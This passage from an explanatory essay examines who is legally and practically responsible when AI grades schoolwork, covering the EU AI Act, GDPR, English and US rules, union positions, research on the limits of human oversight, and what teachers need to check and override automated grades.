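So the Act doesn't yet require any school to give its teachers the power to override a grading program. For a system already in use in December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly or if it is intended for public authorities. A private school that keeps an old grading program unchanged might never have to comply.

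The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives students some protection by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. Where the law allows such decisions, the student can usually demand that a human intervene. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as the decision if others rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, if teachers approve every AI grade without checking it, the grades could legally count as the machine's decisions.

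### Whose tool is it?

When a teacher uses a program that the school has bought, the deployer is normally the school or the authority that runs it. The Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system "under its authority", and a teacher at work acts under the school's authority. The school must then assign oversight, keep records and inform students, and it is liable for any fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches. Countries can decide how far to fine public bodies.

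It is less clear who the deployer is when a teacher uses a private account. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the exception for "a personal non-professional activity", but marking students' essays is professional even at home on a personal subscription. If the school encouraged or knowingly allowed this, it is probably still the deployer. If the school had banned it, the teacher might personally be the deployer.

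The teacher might even count as a provider. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. These include technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system complies, and no teacher could meet them. It is debatable whether asking a chatbot to grade essays changes its purpose in this sense, and regulators may have little interest in pursuing individual teachers. But the risk is a good reason for schools to supply an approved tool, or to say plainly that staff may not use chatbots to decide grades that count.

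### Rules and advice in England and the United States

England has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the Department for Education's policy paper on generative AI is advice. It makes the person who produces a document, and the organisation they belong to, professionally responsible for its quality, whatever tool they used. The teacher at least shares the responsibility with the organisation, but the paper doesn't settle how much of it is the teacher's.

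For coursework that counts towards a qualification, guidance from the exam boards' joint body, the Joint Council for Qualifications, goes further and bars schools from using AI as the only marker. A teacher must review all of the student's work, decide the mark independently of the AI's, and answer for the result. Schools must follow the Council's rules to enter students for exams. The guidance is close to an ideal description of independent judgement, but a teacher who follows it saves little or no reading time.

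Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, students in England can also contest a significant decision and obtain human intervention if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Quickly clicking "approve" would be weak evidence of such involvement.

In the United States, the federal government has mostly given advice. In a July 2025 letter about spending federal money on AI, the Department of Education said that the technology should support teachers, not replace them. The federal law on student records lets families ask a school to correct inaccurate entries, but they can't use it to dispute whether a student deserved a grade.

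Some states gave teachers authority over grades long before AI. In California, a teacher's grade is final unless there was a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetence. Texas law protects a teacher's grade unless it is arbitrary, erroneous or contrary to the district's grading policy. A Texas teacher can therefore have the final say on the grade for a class essay but no power over the machine's score for a state test essay. These laws assume that the teacher decided the grade, and a parent might argue that a teacher who released an AI's grade without reading it didn't decide it.

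Laws that specifically require a person to review a school grade seem to be rare, and recent state laws on AI have focused on other matters. Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026 but let districts decide much of its content. A 2025 Illinois law bars community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a qualified instructor, but it doesn't cover schools or regulate grading.

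Teachers' unions want educators to keep the final decision. The National Education Association, the largest American union, adopted a policy statement in 2024 that opposes basing high-stakes decisions on AI analysis alone. ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, helped write the European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), according to its *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines advise schools but are expressly non-binding. The EU's member governments have also agreed that AI should not undermine teachers' autonomy or working conditions, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU pushes for human-centred AI in education systems*, but this too is a recommendation.

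Teachers' autonomy can conflict with their working conditions. If a union secures its members the final say on every AI grade, they may also become responsible for grades they had no time to read. Collective agreements could address both autonomy and working conditions, for example by setting how many AI grades a teacher has to review in an hour. The AI Act allows agreements that protect workers better than it does.

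### Does a human check protect the student or the company?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two main faults. They ask people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people do badly. They also make it easier for governments to adopt poor algorithms, because the promise of a human check is reassuring and the person who was supposed to catch an error can be blamed for missing it.

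Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The term compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside.

A school could easily leave a teacher to take the blame for errors the teacher had too little time to catch. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program grades 24 of 120 essays wrongly and the school allows two hours to check them all, or one minute each. If the teacher catches 30% of the errors and changes no correct grades, about 17 wrong grades reach students. The school has told parents that a teacher checks every grade, and the company's instructions require it. Those errors therefore look like the teacher's mistakes, although nobody could have checked the essays properly in two hours.

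The Greek grading experiment supports Green's first point, since about half of the error in a harsh mark remained after teachers reviewed it. The Michigan assistants did better with a tool designed for checking, but they probably still missed many errors.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people involved in automated decisions do more than correct errors. They can also, for example, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, or take responsibility for it. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which of these roles a person is there to fill. A teacher who misses many of an automated grader's mistakes might still be the right person to explain a grade or hear why a student thinks it is unfair.

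Appeals show why someone must have the power to correct grades. Reviewing an appeal is much easier than checking 120 essays without knowing where the errors are, because the student points to the paragraph that the program overlooked or explains that half the essay is missing from the scan. The reviewer then has information that the program never had. An appeal system is pointless if nobody can change the grade, as students in England found in 2020.

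However, many errors are never appealed. Students rarely complain about a grade that is too high, and a confident student with determined parents is more likely to complain than an equally deserving one who assumes the computer must be right. Schools therefore need someone to look for errors that nobody reports. Having a teacher mark a random sample of work without seeing the AI's grades is fairer than waiting for complaints, because the check doesn't depend on which students speak up.

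Green's proposal is compatible with most of this. It would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. A school district could do a small version of this by running the planted-error exercise with its teachers before buying a grading program. If the teachers catch only half of the errors, the district shouldn't rely on their review to make the program safe. It could buy a better program, limit this one to practice work, or pay for more checking.

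It seems fairest to hold people responsible for the errors they had the power to prevent. If a program misreads every answer to one question, the company should answer for the fault, and the school should answer for releasing the grades without testing a sample. A teacher who had enough time to look into a student's well-founded complaint but ignored it should answer for that. But if a teacher misses one plausible wrong grade among 120, that is no worse than we should expect from the evidence.

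The law may not give the student much compensation in any of these cases. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost university place. Courts in England and the United States are also generally reluctant to second-guess academic judgement. For most students, a quick correction will help more than a claim for damages.

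### What do teachers need from schools and companies?

Teachers can be held accountable for oversight only if others have made that oversight possible. The table compares the main requirements with those the AI Act will set for high-risk systems.

| What the teacher needs | Who has to supply it | What the AI Act will require |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | The company, with local checks by the school | Accuracy figures in the instructions |
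| Records of what the system proposed | The company builds them, the school keeps them | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| A working override | The company builds it, the school grants permission | The ability to disregard, override or reverse output |
| Time | The school | Only "necessary support" |
| Protection when disagreeing | The school, or a collective agreement | "Authority", but no specific protection for an override |

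The company should give separate accuracy figures for different kinds of work, such as typed and photographed essays, rather than a single figure. It should also say whether the errors tend to be harsh or generous, explain how it measured accuracy, and tell the school when an update has made the old figures useless.

Logs are most useful if they keep the program's original grade beside the final one, with a short reason for any change. A school can then see which rubric items teachers keep correcting, and a student who appeals can see who decided what. The log could also protect the teacher in the example above by showing that the school had allowed one minute per essay. But a head teacher could use the same log to rank staff by how often they disagree with the software, which would discourage them from correcting its grades. Schools should agree with staff beforehand what the records are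 for, and judge overrides by whether they were right, by having a second teacher mark a sample blind.

An override has to take effect everywhere the original result was sent. If a teacher raises a grade in the marking program after it has reached the gradebook, the parents' app and the system that predicts failure, the old grade may remain in all three. A school can test this in ten minutes with an invented student. It can also check whether the person reviewing the grades has permission to change them or has to ask an administrator, who may not be available.

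Teachers have some experience of being judged by an algorithm. Houston's school district used secret software to score teachers by their students' test results, and their union sued. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the ground that teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right, and the district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. Students graded by AI have a similar interest in being able to check their grades, and the AI Act will help them somewhat. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people can complain to a regulator and obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on the high-risk systems the Act lists.

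EU law on whistleblowers protects staff who report breaches of the Act, but changing a B to an A isn't reporting a breach, so a school needs its own rule for when a teacher disagrees with the system. For ordinary classwork, it could let the teacher's grade stand at first. If a manager or student questions the grade, or the data gives reason to doubt it, a colleague could mark the work without seeing either grade, and the department could settle any large difference. The teacher may be wrong, as many were in 2020, but the school shouldn't penalise an honest mistake any more than an honest disagreement with a colleague.
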